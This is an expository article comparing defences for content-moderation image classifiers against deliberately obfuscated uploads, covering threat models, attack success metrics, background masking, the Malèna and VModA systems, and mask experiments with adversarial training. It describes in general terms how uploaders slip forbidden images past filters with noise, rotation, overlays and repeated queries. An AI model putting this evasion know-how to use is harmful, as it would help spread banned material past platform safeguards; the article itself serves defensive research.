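# Defending image classifiers against obfuscated images: input preprocessing compared with adversarial training

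## Obfuscated images and the two places to defend a classifier

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, or a score for each of several possible labels. Online platforms run classifiers over what their users upload, to catch pornography, graphic violence, pirated broadcasts and other material that the platforms' rules forbid, since human moderators could never look at all of it. Some uploaders respond by altering the picture first. An *obfuscation* is a deliberate change to an image, often plainly visible, that misleads a classifier while people still recognise the content. Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, use the word in this sense and built a test set of 22 such alterations. (Works on privacy, such as *Sanitization of Multimedia Content* (2022) and *AuraMask* (2026),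 also use "obfuscation" for blurring or disguising faces and other private details, which is not the meaning here.)

The uploader can change a picture visibly because the people who look at it often do not mind. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, give the example of someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who have not paid for it. The stream has to get past software that checks for copies, but the viewers want to watch the boxing and will put up with an obviously altered picture, so they are in effect colluding with the streamer. Real advertisers have also relied on visible changes. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, collected illicit advertising images with distortions that anyone could see. As recently as July, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*,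 found that simple alterations could turn "unsafe" decisions into "safe" ones at three established commercial image-moderation services while people could still recognise the content.

### Two neighbouring problems

Most research on attacks against image classifiers concerns something narrower. In a *small-perturbation attack* the attacker starts from an image x with the correct label y and searches for the change δ to its pixel values that does the most harm, within a fixed size limit:

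δ* = argmax L(x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. A common measure of size is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the limit ε on this size is the *perturbation budget*. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8, which is usually too little to notice. L depends on the particular classifier, so the result of the search does too.

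A limit on changes to pixel values is a poor measure of what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting an image sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but, for most images, a large one by any measure based on pixel values. They also looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need a change that nobody could detect, and found no compelling example. They acknowledge that a less noticeable attack may last longer or be easier to deny, but for someone uploading forbidden pictures this is a convenience at most. A defence that works within the limit may still fail on a rotated picture, which lies far outside it.

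Images also suffer damage with no attacker involved. Cameras shake or miss their focus, fog drifts in, and compression leaves artefacts. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, reproduced 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. They score a classifier f by its average performance over a set C of corruptions:

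corruption robustness = average, over c in C, of the probability that f(c(x)) = y

The average is meant to reflect how often each corruption occurs. It is the wrong measure when an attacker chooses the corruption, because the attacker will use whichever alteration works. An identical blur can be natural damage from camera movement or an obfuscation that an uploader added to get past a filter. *NAPPure* (2025) makes the same distinction between image restoration, which repairs damage that occurred without an adversary, and defence against attacks, which must handle the worst case.

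An obfuscation is made with hostile intent, like a small-perturbation attack, but it can change the pixels by any amount, as natural damage can. Many obfuscations are ordinary edits that the uploader makes without computing anything about the classifier.

### Where an obfuscation acts

Stimberg and colleagues group their obfuscations by technique, into colour changes, transformations, compositions, overlays and alterations made with machine learning, though they call the grouping very loose. Grouping obfuscations by where the alteration lies in the picture is more useful for comparing defences, because a defence that discards part of an image can only remove what the attacker put in that part.

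| Type | What the alteration touches | Nearest groups in Stimberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Background | The surroundings of the subject, while the subject keeps its own appearance, perhaps at a smaller size | Compositions, which set the picture inside another scene or a border |
| Patch or overlay | A bounded area, or a layer such as text, icons or a second picture on top of the first | Overlays; computed patches, from the machine-learning group |
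| Whole image | Subject and background alike | Colour changes, transformations, restyling with machine learning |
| Subject | Only the pixels of the person or thing that the classifier should recognise | None |

The last row is empty because Stimberg and colleagues chose obfuscations that they could apply to any image, whatever it contains, and which therefore cannot single out the subject. An uploader with an image editor can alter the subject specifically, but has a reason to limit the changes, since people are supposed to recognise the subject and every change to it makes that harder.

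Real cases can fit more than one row. A small sticker in the corner of a photograph is a patch, but it also lies entirely on the background. Half-transparent text across the full frame is an overlay, but part of it covers the subject. Removing the background leaves that part in place, much as it would with a whole-image change. A picture placed inside another scene keeps its original background, so a defence has two backgrounds to remove. It is safest to apply the types to pixels rather than whole obfuscations, because a defence may work against only some of the changes that a single obfuscation makes.

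### Changing the input or changing the model

The behaviour of a classifier f depends on its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit a collection of labelled examples. In a content filter, the output f(x) for an image x is either flag or pass, often decided by comparing a score with a threshold.

A *preprocessing defence* applies a transformation T to the uploaded image x before the classifier f, so the system's answer is f(T(x)). T might blank out everything except the subject, smooth or compress the image, or rebuild it with a generative model. The aim is to remove the attacker's change while keeping the information f needs.

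The other approach leaves the image alone and changes the weights of f through training. In *adversarial training*, the best-known version, developers repeatedly compute perturbed images that maximise the current model's error and train the model to label them correctly. They can also train on images altered by a fixed set of obfuscations, without searching for the perturbations that maximise error.

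*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) drew this division between "model-specific" defences, which work through the learning procedure, and "model-agnostic" ones, which try to remove the perturbation from the input. *NADD* (2026) still makes the same distinction. Because T does not change the weights, a platform can put it in front of a classifier that it has bought and cannot retrain, and *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) places input transformations among the defences that keep the model unchanged. However, T adds computation to every upload. Training-based defences do most of their extra work before deployment. *DBLP* (2025) lists the common complaints about adversarial training: the developers must retrain the entire model, accuracy on ordinary images tends to drop, and the protection often carries over poorly to attacks that the training did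 not include.

Preprocessing can also reduce accuracy on images that nobody has attacked. T runs on every picture, and most of the pictures an ordinary platform receives are benign. A classifier trained on complete photographs may do worse on subjects cut out against a blank background. The developers can fix this by retraining f on the output of T, which changes the model as well as the input. A platform can also combine the two families of defense deliberately.

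Much of the published evidence on both preprocessing and adversarial training comes from small-perturbation attacks. *NAPPure* notes that researchers have tested purification (preprocessing that rebuilds the image) mainly on perturbations that add something to each pixel value, and have not fully examined how it performs on other changes. Rotations, warps and many compositions don't work this way, so a good result against small perturbations is weak evidence that a defense works against obfuscated images.

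### What the attacker knows

A defence that works against one attacker may be worthless against a better-informed one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST (2025)) sorts attackers by their knowledge of the system. The least informed attacker knows only that there is a filter, and uploads an altered picture in the hope that it gets through. Another can submit images and see the system's outputs, which may be only decisions or may include confidence scores. Scores are more useful to the attacker because they show whether a change has helped, even if the decision stays the same. NIST calls both cases *black-box*. A *white-box* attacker knows the whole system, including the architecture, the weights and the training data, and *grey-box* covers everything in between. Few real uploaders have white-box knowledge, but researchers study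 that case because it shows how a defence performs against the strongest attacker.

An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the defence, and a *non-adaptive attack* ignores it. With a pipeline f(T(x)), the two are easy to confuse because an attacker can know f completely without knowing that T comes before it. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* describes a setting in which the model's architecture and weights are public as grey-box. This is the right label, because what matters for a preprocessing defence is whether the attacker has taken account of T. An attacker who can query the finished system gets answers that reflect both T and f, so trial and error works against both even if the attacker doesn't know T exists.

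It also matters whether the attacker can respond to the defender's model. Gilmer and colleagues observe that any procedure for altering images that does not depend on the model produces a fixed population of altered images, which the defender can sample and train on. If the attacker recomputes the alteration for each new version of the model, the population is no longer fixed, and the defender has to prepare for attacks that do not exist yet.

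NIST describes a case study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are web pages that imitate real ones to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 deliberate attempts at evasion, which used fairly simple edits instead of optimisation. This supports the view that obfuscation is the usual threat in practice, but it is not conclusive, because the sample included only uncertain cases and would have missed any optimised attack that produced a confident wrong answer.

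### Measuring a defence

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered images that a system labels correctly. For a preprocessing defence, the system is f(T(x)), so the tester has to apply T to these images too. *Robust accuracy* is the share of attacked images that the system labels correctly. *VanillaBench* (2026) says that papers on robust models normally report these two numbers, but objects that a clean accuracy of, say, 84% does not show whether the defence lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points or 10. To work that out, the reader also needs the clean accuracy of an undefended model on the same task.

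A robust accuracy figure is meaningless without the name of the attack and its budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers, list results separately for different measures of perturbation size and for common corruptions. They also warn that evaluations are error-prone and tend to overestimate robustness. Overestimates occur because an attack can fail to find a harmful perturbation that exists, and the classifier is then credited with an image that a better attack would have made it misclassify. A published figure for robust accuracy under a small-perturbation attack is therefore an upper bound, which later attacks may lower.

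For content filters a third number is often the most direct. The *attack success rate* counts only images that the system flagged to begin with and gives the share of them that pass after the alteration. Write s(x) for the answer of the complete system, with its defence if it has one, and o(x) for the image after the obfuscation o. Alecci and colleagues' definition then becomes:

attack success rate of o = (number of images with s(x) = flag and s(o(x)) = pass) ÷ (number of images with s(x) = flag)

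Suppose that a filter flags 1,000 images before obfuscation and that 120 of them pass afterwards. The attack success rate is 120/1,000, or 12%.

Accuracy on the same test differs from the attack success rate. Suppose the 1,000 images came from a set of 1,250 forbidden ones, and the filter had missed the other 250 before any obfuscation. Its clean accuracy on forbidden images is 80%. If those 250 still pass after the obfuscation, its robust accuracy against this obfuscation is 880/1,250, or 70.4%. The success rate excludes the 250, so it is a fairer way to compare the robustness of filters with different clean accuracy on forbidden images. It also excludes innocent pictures. A filter that flagged every upload would be useless but have an attack success rate of zero, so the success rate should be reported with the clean accuracy on permitted images.

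The success rate of a single obfuscation can understate how many images a persistent uploader gets past the classifier. If a second obfuscation also succeeds on 12% of the same 1,000 images, the share that gets through in at least one version is between 12%, if both succeed on the same images, and 24%, if they succeed on entirely different ones.

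## How segmentation removes the background before classification

Background suppression is a preprocessing defence that keeps the subject of a picture and blanks, blurs or crops away everything around it. A typical system goes through five steps:

1. Find the subject, for example with a detector for people.
2. Predict a *segmentation mask*, which marks each pixel as belonging to the subject or to the background.
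3. Blank or blur the background pixels, or crop the picture to the subject.
4. Resize the result to the dimensions that the classifier accepts.
5. Run the classifier.

Vaishnavi, Cong and colleagues (2019), in *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, write the blanking step as a function F that treats each pixel separately:

F(x)_jk = x_jk if x_jk is in S_FG, and 0 otherwise

Here x_jk is the pixel in row j and column k, S_FG is the set of foreground pixels, and 0 is black. To allow other fill colours, let the mask be a grid m, with m_jk = 1 on the subject and 0 on the background. For a fill colour c the rule becomes:

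T(x)_jk = m_jk · x_jk + (1 − m_jk) · c

If an attacker adds δ_jk to each pixel and the mask doesn't change, the filter's output changes by m_jk · δ_jk, which is zero in the background and δ_jk on the subject. The mask is guaranteed not to change only if it is an *oracle mask*, which comes from human annotation or the unattacked image. In practice, a filter has to predict m from the uploaded image, so the attacker can try to change the mask too.

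### Where the mask comes from

Older systems separate subject from background by colour and position. A graph-cut algorithm links neighbouring pixels, giving similar pixels stronger links, and then splits the picture in two by cutting the set of links with the lowest total strength. Vaishnavi and colleagues used this method on German road signs, with pixels sampled near the centre of each image as examples of the sign. The method suits road signs because they usually sit in the middle of the frame and have regular shapes and contrasting colours. Even so, the masks kept only about 25% of the pixels, and Vaishnavi and colleagues attributed this to imperfections in their segmenter. For everyday photographs, they used masks that human annotators had drawn.

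A segmenter learns the outlines of particular kinds of object from annotated images. Mask R-CNN, a widely used example, proposes rectangular regions, names the object in each, and predicts which pixels in the rectangle belong to it. In *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023) trained a newer network, Mask2Former, to separate birds from everything else. A segmenter keeps only the kinds of object it was trained to find. One trained on people suits a pornography filter, but in a weapons filter it would remove a gun lying on a table along with the background.

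Promptable segmenters have no fixed list of classes. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines whatever a user indicates with a point or a box, or produces masks for everything in the picture. The original SAM doesn't name its masks, so another component has to select the relevant one. Its successor SAM 3 accepts text prompts. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) also tests SAM 3 as a classifier, prompting it with each class name and choosing the class whose mask covers the largest area.

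The quality of the mask affects the final label. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested one classifier with two sources of masks on images with misleading backgrounds. It labelled 68.0% of the images correctly with masks from a dedicated segmentation model and 57.7% with masks from a method that learns to separate objects without annotated outlines. The segmentation model was trained on 151,000 images, compared with 11 million for SAM, so a good mask generator does not need a training set as large as SAM's.

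### Hard masks, soft masks and boxes

A hard mask contains only zeros and ones. Developers usually make one by setting a threshold on the segmenter's confidence that a pixel belongs to the subject. A high threshold lets in little background but can cut off hair, fingers and other fine details, while a low one keeps these details along with a rim of background. *Automated Background Swapping*, which creates training images by moving subjects onto new backgrounds, therefore uses two thresholds, one to cut out a clean subject and another to obtain a background with little of the subject left in it.

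In a soft mask, m_jk can take any value between 0 and 1. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) describes a learned soft mask that preserved the correct label for a jay on a beach, which an unmasked classifier had called a sea lion. Soft masks tolerate errors at the edge of the subject better, but they also let more of the background through. By the formula above, a background pixel with a weight of 0.2 passes on a fifth of whatever the attacker added to it.

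The developers can also leave the picture intact and supply the mask as extra information. A colour image has three channels, for red, green and blue, and *Alpha-CLIP* (2023) adds the mask as a fourth. It takes CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text, and trains it further on millions of images with this extra channel. The classifier can still use the background as context, but any obfuscation there can still affect it. Rubinstein and colleagues compared the two approaches on birds in front of mismatched scenery. Filling the background with grey and cropping raised accuracy on the worst-scoring group of pictures by 12 percentage points, and the extra channel raised it by 9. The two methods used different versions of CLIP, so the comparison is not exact.

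A *bounding box* is simpler than a mask. The system crops the picture to a rectangle around the subject, which discards distant background but keeps whatever lies inside the rectangle. Vaishnavi and colleagues cropped everyday photographs to square patches around single objects, and only about 56% of the pixels belonged to the object. Without masking, an attacker could still have used the remaining 44%. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) found masks more robust to small-perturbation attacks but reached no general conclusion about whether masks or boxes give better accuracy on ordinary images.

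Many systems blank the background and then crop the image. Cropping helps against compositions because it restores a shrunken subject to a normal size. However, if the subject is 60 pixels wide and the classifier requires an input 224 pixels wide, the system has to enlarge the crop almost fourfold. Enlarging adds no detail, so the result is blurry. *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) gives this blurring and the loss of context as reasons to mark the region on the full picture instead.

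### What to put in place of the background

Filling the removed background with black, the obvious choice, can determine the label the classifier assigns. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares of ImageNet photographs and classified the results with a ResNet-50. This is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and therefore needs a value at every pixel. The ResNet-50's predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the labels had little connection with what remained. The experiment probably overstates the harm from removing a background, because scattered black squares look more like a crossword than a single blank surround does.

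Grey, random colours, noise and blur are common alternatives, and Jain and colleagues find no clear justification for preferring any of them. *Can masking background and object reduce static bias for zero-shot action recognition?* (2025) uses a new random colour for each video because a single fixed colour might not help a model learn useful features. Blur avoids hard artificial edges, but it spreads out a large banner instead of removing it.

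A vision transformer makes it possible to avoid the fill. This type of classifier divides the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. The system can drop the background tokens without replacing them. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer usually kept its original label or moved to a related one, even with large parts of the image missing. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives more recent examples of the same contrast. The mask becomes coarser, though, because a patch on the edge of the subject has to be kept or dropped whole.

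Blacking out pixels before an image reaches a transformer has a different effect from dropping tokens, because the blank patches still become tokens. *Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation with Mask-adapted CLIP* (2022) points out that these tokens are zero-valued, unlike those CLIP receives for natural images. It trains replacement tokens for the blank areas and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. To do this, a platform would need access to the model's internal processing, which a purchased moderation service may not provide.

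### Whether to retrain the classifier

The accuracy lost by adding a mask in front of an unchanged classifier depends heavily on the classifier. Aniraj and colleagues measured this loss on photographs of 200 bird species, with the background filled in black. They trained only the final layer of each network. The table gives clean accuracy for four of their six networks.

| Classifier | Trained and tested on original photographs | Trained on originals, tested on masked photographs | Trained and tested on masked photographs |
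|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | 88.0% | 77.5% | 85.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | 88.1% | 78.7% | 87.4% |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 89.2% | 87.7% | 90.1% |
| ViT-L (transformer) | 89.8% | 88.9% | 91.1% |

Without retraining, the mask lowered the convolutional networks' accuracy by about 10 percentage points and the transformers' by only 1 or 2. Retraining the final layer recovered most of the loss for the convolutional networks and left the transformers slightly more accurate than before. When Aniraj and colleagues retrained all of ConvNeXt-B, it reached 90.3% on masked photographs, compared with 89.6% for the same network trained and tested on originals. The type of network may not explain the whole difference between the convolutional networks and the transformers, because the transformers also received larger images and had different initial training.

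These figures measure clean accuracy on photographs in which only the bird matters. They suggest that a platform with a modern transformer can add a mask with little loss of accuracy, while one with an older convolutional filter will probably need to retrain it.

Aniraj and colleagues also tried applying the mask inside the network, by deleting the features at background locations. This worked less well on unfamiliar backgrounds than masking the image itself. By the later layers, each feature also contains information from surrounding pixels, so the features that the mask keeps include some information about the background.

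### One region or several

A picture may contain several people and objects, and the system has to decide which of them to classify. Rubinstein and colleagues generate a mask for every object, blank everything outside each mask in turn, and keep the region that scores highest as the likely subject. On pictures with swapped backgrounds, the classifier was right 91.9% of the time without any masking. When the system chose the region on which an ensemble of five classifiers was most certain, accuracy fell to 88.6%. When it could use the correct label to choose, which no working filter can do, accuracy rose to 95.2%. The masks were the same in both cases, so the drop came from choosing the wrong regions.

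A content filter can avoid choosing a region by classifying all of them and flagging the picture if any is forbidden. An attacker then has to disguise every forbidden region instead of just one. This causes more false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of innocent regions, and its errors on different regions are independent, the filter will flag 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, of innocent pictures with five regions. The classifier also has to run once per region.

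### Malèna

Yuan and colleagues built a system of this kind, Malèna, to search Chinese social media for obfuscated sexual advertising. They based its design on the advertiser's need to include contact details so that people can buy, and to leave some of the sexual content visible to attract them. Malèna therefore examines the people in a picture separately, so that heavy distortion in one place does not hide a clearer area in another.

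Malèna first works out the true format of each file, since forums often give every image the same extension, and splits animations into frames. If successive frames look alike, it keeps only the first. It then discards pictures that contain neither text nor a QR code. Because some advertisers distort their QR codes so that common scanners cannot find them, Malèna converts the picture to black and white at seven brightness thresholds and searches each version for the code's corner squares.

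Mask R-CNN then locates the people, and Malèna keeps each region that scores above 0.8 confidence. It crops the picture to each person's bounding box and passes the crop to a ResNet-50 trained to recognise explicit content. Cropping removes the background outside the box, but the background inside it remains because the mask is only added as a fourth channel, as in Alpha-CLIP. A picture becomes a candidate if any region is classified as explicit. If Mask R-CNN finds nobody, the picture passes as harmless. Finally, Malèna runs four existing detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, on each candidate and reports it only if at least one of them misses it. This last step was for the research, and a platform would not need it.

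To evaluate Malèna, Yuan and colleagues hand-labelled 250 obfuscated advertisements and 250 other images, all from the same social media collection. Malèna flagged 233 images, of which 212 were advertisements. Its precision, the share of flagged images that were advertisements, was therefore 91%, and its recall, the share of advertisements it flagged, was 85%.

| Stage | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
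| Finding text or QR codes | 98% | 90% |
| Locating people | 89% | 96% |
| Detecting explicit content | 80% | 93% |
| Whole system | 91% | 85% |

Of the 38 advertisements that Malèna missed, 26 failed because it did not find the text, 2 because it did not locate the person properly, and 10 because the ResNet-50 did not recognise the content. So the region step lost very few advertisements. But Yuan and colleagues did not test Malèna without the regions or without the masks, so their evaluation cannot show how much either contributed. They say the mask reduces the influence of areas outside the body, which is plausible but untested.

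Their results do show that the training data mattered. They first trained the explicit-content detector with celebrity photographs as its innocent examples, then added women in casual clothes, and then athletes, single body parts and clothing. The area under the curve, which measures how well a detector separates two groups (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), rose from 0.64 to 0.72 and then to 0.94. Innocent pictures with a lot of bare skin were more important for improving the detector than any change to its design.

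Malèna scanned about 4.04 million images from Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo and found 4,353 obfuscated advertisements, or roughly one in every 930 images. Half of the test set was advertisements, so Malèna's 91% precision there does not apply to the platforms. It wrongly reported 21 of the 250 innocent test images. At that rate, it would have produced around 340,000 false alarms across the four million images, far more than the 4,353 it reported. Either the innocent test images were unusually difficult or a further check removed many mistakes from the final count.

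Of the 4,353 advertisements, 35.6% evaded all four existing detectors. The best detector, Yahoo's, caught 39.7%. These figures make the detectors look somewhat worse than they were, because Malèna had already dropped every advertisement that all four caught. The figures also leave out any advertisement that Malèna itself missed. The most common alterations were added noise (48.9% of the images), covering part of the picture (34.8%) and rotation (24.9%). Removing the background does little to counter noise or rotation that also affects the person.

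The whole process took about 2.3 seconds per image on one consumer graphics card, or about 1.3 seconds without the four comparison detectors. Yuan and colleagues describe Malèna as a measurement tool, not a robust detector.

### Moderation systems since 2025

Newer systems replace the purpose-built classifier with a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a written question and replies in text. The platform can then change its rules by rewriting the question. These systems still divide the picture into regions, but mainly to keep the model from missing small details.

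*VModA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first enlarges and sharpens the picture. One model lists the objects, people and scenes in it, and another draws a box around each. The vision-language model then receives the full picture with one region marked, next to an enlarged view of that region. Bao and colleagues keep the full picture because a crop on its own led the model to invent what lay outside it. *RESAnything* (2025), which matches regions of a picture to written descriptions, also adds the original picture with a box drawn on it, because its model usually failed to identify actions or relationships from a masked crop alone. Including the full picture restores the context but also restores the background, along with any obfuscation there.

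VModA flags a picture if any of its checks finds a violation, whether in the text, the whole image, an enlarged region or a later written description. On 1,000 pornographic and 1,000 neutral images, Bao and colleagues report 99.7% recall and 93.2% precision with one of the models they tried, or about 73 neutral images wrongly flagged. Microsoft's commercial service had almost the same precision but a lower recall of 96.9%. The comparison covers the complete system, so it does not show how much the enlarged regions contributed.

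Masks play a larger part in the system that Hang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious Image Analysis via Vision-Language Segmentation Fusion*, designed to find forbidden content and show where it is. SAM produces masks for everything in the picture, and the system merges any two that overlap by more than half (the shared area divided by their combined area). It ranks the results by position, size and SAM's confidence, and keeps the top few. For each one it creates two versions of the picture, one with the region blacked out and one with everything else blacked out. A vision-language model then judges whether each version is harmful:

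score = e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b)

Here a and b are the model's raw outputs for "harmful" and "harmless". A region matters if hiding it lowers the score. The system combines the scored masks into a heatmap that marks the syringe, weapon or exposed body part for a human moderator.

On a sample of 100 images, the heatmap covered 85.8% of the harmful elements that annotators had outlined, with 78.1% precision. When asked directly for boxes, the vision-language model found under 60% of the elements, though its boxes were rarely wrong. Without merging, each image had 30 to 50 masks instead of 1 to 5, and recall and precision both fell by about a fifth, since a fragment such as a single frightened eye means little by itself. Keeping only the highest-scoring mask reduced recall by 45%. The black fill sometimes distorted the scores. In one pornographic image, the hair scored as the most harmful part, probably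 because blacking it out had damaged the meaning of the picture.

The design's last step weakens it as a defence against obfuscated backgrounds. The system rescales the heatmap to run from 0 to 1, then multiplies it by the score of the original, unmasked picture. If a border or surrounding scene lowers that score to 0.1, no part of the heatmap can exceed 0.1, however clearly a mask has isolated the forbidden object. To protect against such obfuscations, a platform would have to base its decision on the separate regions, as Malèna does.

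Hang and colleagues also propose running several segmenters in parallel and combining their masks, so that an attacker would have to fool all of them. Their experiments use only SAM, so they did not test whether combining segmenters helps.

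## What experiments with background masks found

Background suppression should help against a small-perturbation attack because it leaves the attacker fewer pixels with which to influence the score. The effect is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value x_i by a fixed weight w_i and adds up the results:

score = w·x = Σ w_i x_i

To push the score down as far as a perturbation budget of ε allows, the attacker lowers every pixel with a positive weight by ε and raises every pixel with a negative one by ε. Each pixel then takes ε·|w_i| off the score:

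largest drop = ε · Σ |w_i|, over all pixels i that the attacker controls

A mask that blacks out the background deletes the background's terms from this sum. Take a picture of six pixels, with values between 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.1:

| Pixel | Weight | Value | Contribution to score | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Subject 2 | −0.6 | 0.7 | −0.42 | 0.06 |
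| Subject 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Background 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Background 2 | −0.3 | 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.03 |
| Background 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The score is 0.40 with or without the mask, because the background's contributions cancel out. If the filter flags any picture that scores above 0.15, an attacker can get the unmasked picture through by lowering its score by 0.30, to 0.10. The mask limits the reduction to 0.20, which leaves the score at 0.20, so the filter still flags the picture.

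A background's effects on the score rarely cancel out as they do in this example. If this background had added 0.25 to the score, the attacker could have lowered the unmasked score only to 0.35, and the mask would have made the filter easier to fool. For a forbidden picture and a fixed threshold, the mask helps only if the background adds less to the score than the attacker could subtract by changing it (0.10 here).

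A similar rule holds for small changes to a neural network's input, even though the network is not linear. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) shows that the attack raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, where a pixel's gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with that pixel. A blacked-out pixel has a gradient of zero as long as the mask stays the same.

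### Does robustness depend on the number of pixels?

Vaishnavi and colleagues suggest that masks work because they reduce the number of inputs. They cite Simon-Gabriel and colleagues for the claim that robustness scales as 1/√d, where d is the number of input values. The argument starts with a network's random weights before training. Developers usually set the variance of these weights inversely proportional to the number of inputs, which keeps signals about the same size from layer to layer. A typical weight then has a size of about 1/√d, so the attacker's influence, which depends on the combined size of d such weights, grows as about d × 1/√d = √d. An earlier prediction that this influence grows in proportion to d ignored how weights shrink as inputs are added.

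If a mask keeps a fraction p of the pixels, the rule predicts that an attacker needs a budget 1/√p times as large to raise the loss by the same amount. Vaishnavi and colleagues kept 56% of the pixels in everyday photographs, which gives a factor of about 1.34, so a budget of 8/255 would have to rise to about 10.7/255. They kept 25% in road signs, which gives a factor of 2, so the same budget would have to rise to 16/255. Because the rule is about loss, it does not predict robust accuracy.

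The proof compares networks with different numbers of inputs, whereas masking a picture keeps the same network and sets some inputs to zero. For a single layer of random weights, the factor is the same if the damage is measured relative to the typical size of the score, because blanking pixels also shrinks the score.

The proof covers untrained networks. To test whether the relationship holds after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels across to as many as 256 by copying neighbouring pixels. Vulnerability still grew with √d after ordinary training. Adversarial training weakened this dependence and, when strong enough, removed it.

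More recent experiments found an effect in the same direction but a different role for adversarial training. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank detailed photographs to between 64 and 400 pixels across and trained separate networks at each size. Attacks became easier as resolution rose, even against adversarially trained networks. For one of these, a ResNet-50 that classified vegetable seeds, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of images was 5.6 times smaller at 400 pixels than at 64. The typical change to a pixel was therefore about 2.4 times smaller, whereas the 1/√d rule predicts 6.25 times. The paper leaves open whether the cause is the geometry of images or the design of the networks.

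Neither group tested masks, which keep all the detail of the subject, whereas lowering the resolution discards detail from the whole picture. On photographs with a true resolution of 256 pixels, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that adversarial training balanced accuracy and robustness better with the originals than with shrunken copies. Reducing the number of inputs is therefore not an advantage if the lost inputs were useful.

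### Masks with and without adversarial training

Vaishnavi and colleagues got the idea of testing masks from research on MNIST, a collection of white handwritten digits on black backgrounds. Turning every pixel fully black or fully white makes classifiers of these digits much more robust, but it does little for classifiers of colour photographs. The researchers suspected that it works on digits because it resets the background to black. If so, removing the background from photographs should help too.

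They tested this on two image collections. The first came from MS-COCO, a set of everyday photographs with hand-drawn outlines around the objects. They cut out single objects of ten kinds, including chairs, cars, umbrellas and sheep, and shrank them to 32 × 32 pixels, which gave 100,000 training and 51,271 test images. The second, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), has about 50,000 images of 43 kinds of road sign.

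For each collection, VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, was trained in four ways: on images with or without their backgrounds, using either normal or adversarial training. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves each pixel in the direction that raises the loss while keeping the pixel's total change within a set budget. It took ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255.

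| Training | Background | MS-COCO, clean accuracy | MS-COCO, robust accuracy | GTSRB, clean accuracy | GTSRB, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Kept | 79.46% | 2.28% | 98.04% | 18.69% |
| Normal | Masked | 81.64% | 3.01% | 98.04% | 38.38% |
| Adversarial | Kept | 61.51% | 30.80% | 89.54% | 55.25% |
| Adversarial | Masked | 72.92% | 53.62% | 91.20% | 64.57% |

With adversarial training, masks raised robust accuracy by 22.8 percentage points on MS-COCO and 9.3 on GTSRB. The paper's conclusion lists these gains as 21.8 and 1.7, which do not match its results. The 1.7 is probably the rise in clean accuracy on GTSRB, from 89.54% to 91.20%.

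On everyday objects, masks were almost useless without adversarial training. With a mask alone, the classifier was right about 3% of the time under attack; with adversarial training alone, it was right ten times as often. The 1/√d rule suggests a possible reason. If the mask makes a budget of 8/255 about as harmful as 6/255 would be without it, a normally trained network may be so fragile that it fails at either budget.

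Masks and adversarial training worked much better together. On MS-COCO, adding masks to the adversarially trained network raised its robust accuracy by about 23 points. Of the images the network classified correctly before the attack, it still classified about 50% correctly under attack without masks and 74% with them. If that share had stayed at 50%, robust accuracy with masks would have been about 36.5%. Better clean accuracy therefore explains roughly 6 of the 23 points, and the rest came from greater resistance to the attack.

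Masks also reduced the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. On MS-COCO, the loss was 18 points with the background present and 9 with it removed. On road signs, the loss fell from 8.5 points to 6.8.

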